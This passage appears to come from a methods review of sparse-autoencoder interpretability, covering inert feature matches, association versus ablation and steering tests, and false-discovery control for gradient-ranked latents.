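| Well-trained | 22 of 22 variables | 2 (9%) |
| Degraded | 18 of 22 variables | 3 (17%) |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 83 concepts | 1 (14%) |

The abstract gives a much higher figure, saying that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar in a degraded SAE are inert. That number comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matches were inert, but the 22 include matches below the bar. Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed. The GPT-2 result is too small to give a precise estimate, since one in seven is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 58%.

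The inert matches in the well-trained SAE arose because the network had stored some pairs of variables as opposite directions on one axis. The SAE learned a single latent for the axis, and because latents can't be negative, it was active for one variable and inactive for the other. Ignoring the sign made the latent look like an almost perfect match for both. Keeping the sign would have revealed the problem without any intervention.

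A screen of activations would not make this mistake, because a latent that is always zero can't be associated with anything. But it would also have discarded Bal's silent latents, whose directions were excellent for steering. When Bal forced them to take a value with the correct negative sign, the missing variable appeared in the output, and the effect on it was 143 to 310 times the average effect on the other variables.

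### When association is enough

A latent that is active on toxic text is useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't affect the output. The relevant test is whether it predicts toxicity on new text, including text from other sources and text written to avoid detection, rather than what happens when it is ablated. The "reasoning" latents would do badly on a similar test, because inserting a few words could cause a false alarm.

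Guo and colleagues also consider association a good way to find candidate features, but they object to treating it as evidence about what an intervention will do.

Interventions also have weaknesses. In the example of the twin latents, ablating A produces a combination of activations that the later layers have never received. The change in output shows what ablating A does, but it may reveal little about how the model uses A on ordinary prompts. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, found that ablation often missed features that mattered. It instead used steering in both directions, which can reveal effects that a latent suppresses as well as those it promotes. However, steering also takes the model outside its usual range of activations, and the study treats its choice of steering strength as only a convention. A test is therefore most informative when it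 uses the same intervention, at the same strength, that the researcher plans to use in practice.

### Adding error control to a gradient ranking

Ranking latents by attribution does not limit false discoveries. A rule that always takes the ten highest scores returns ten latents even if none of them matters. Guo and colleagues measured the effects of their sets on held-out prompts, which makes the effect sizes fair but does not bound the share of useless latents in a set.

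A researcher can control the false discovery rate by using gradients to search for features and ablation to test them. She computes attributions for all 24,576 latents of an SAE on one set of prompts and keeps the 100 that rank highest. She then ablates each of these on fresh prompts and applies BH to the p-values, or e-BH to e-values. If each ablation lowers the model's preference for the right answer on 60% of prompts, the simple betting rule would need about 29,000 ablated runs to make six discoveries at a 5% target. Testing the whole dictionary would take nearly 14 million.

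The gradient search can miss latents that affect the output only when their activation changes by a large amount. If a later layer responds only to whether a latent is active, a small change in the latent's activation has no effect, so its attribution is zero and it would not be among the 100 candidates.
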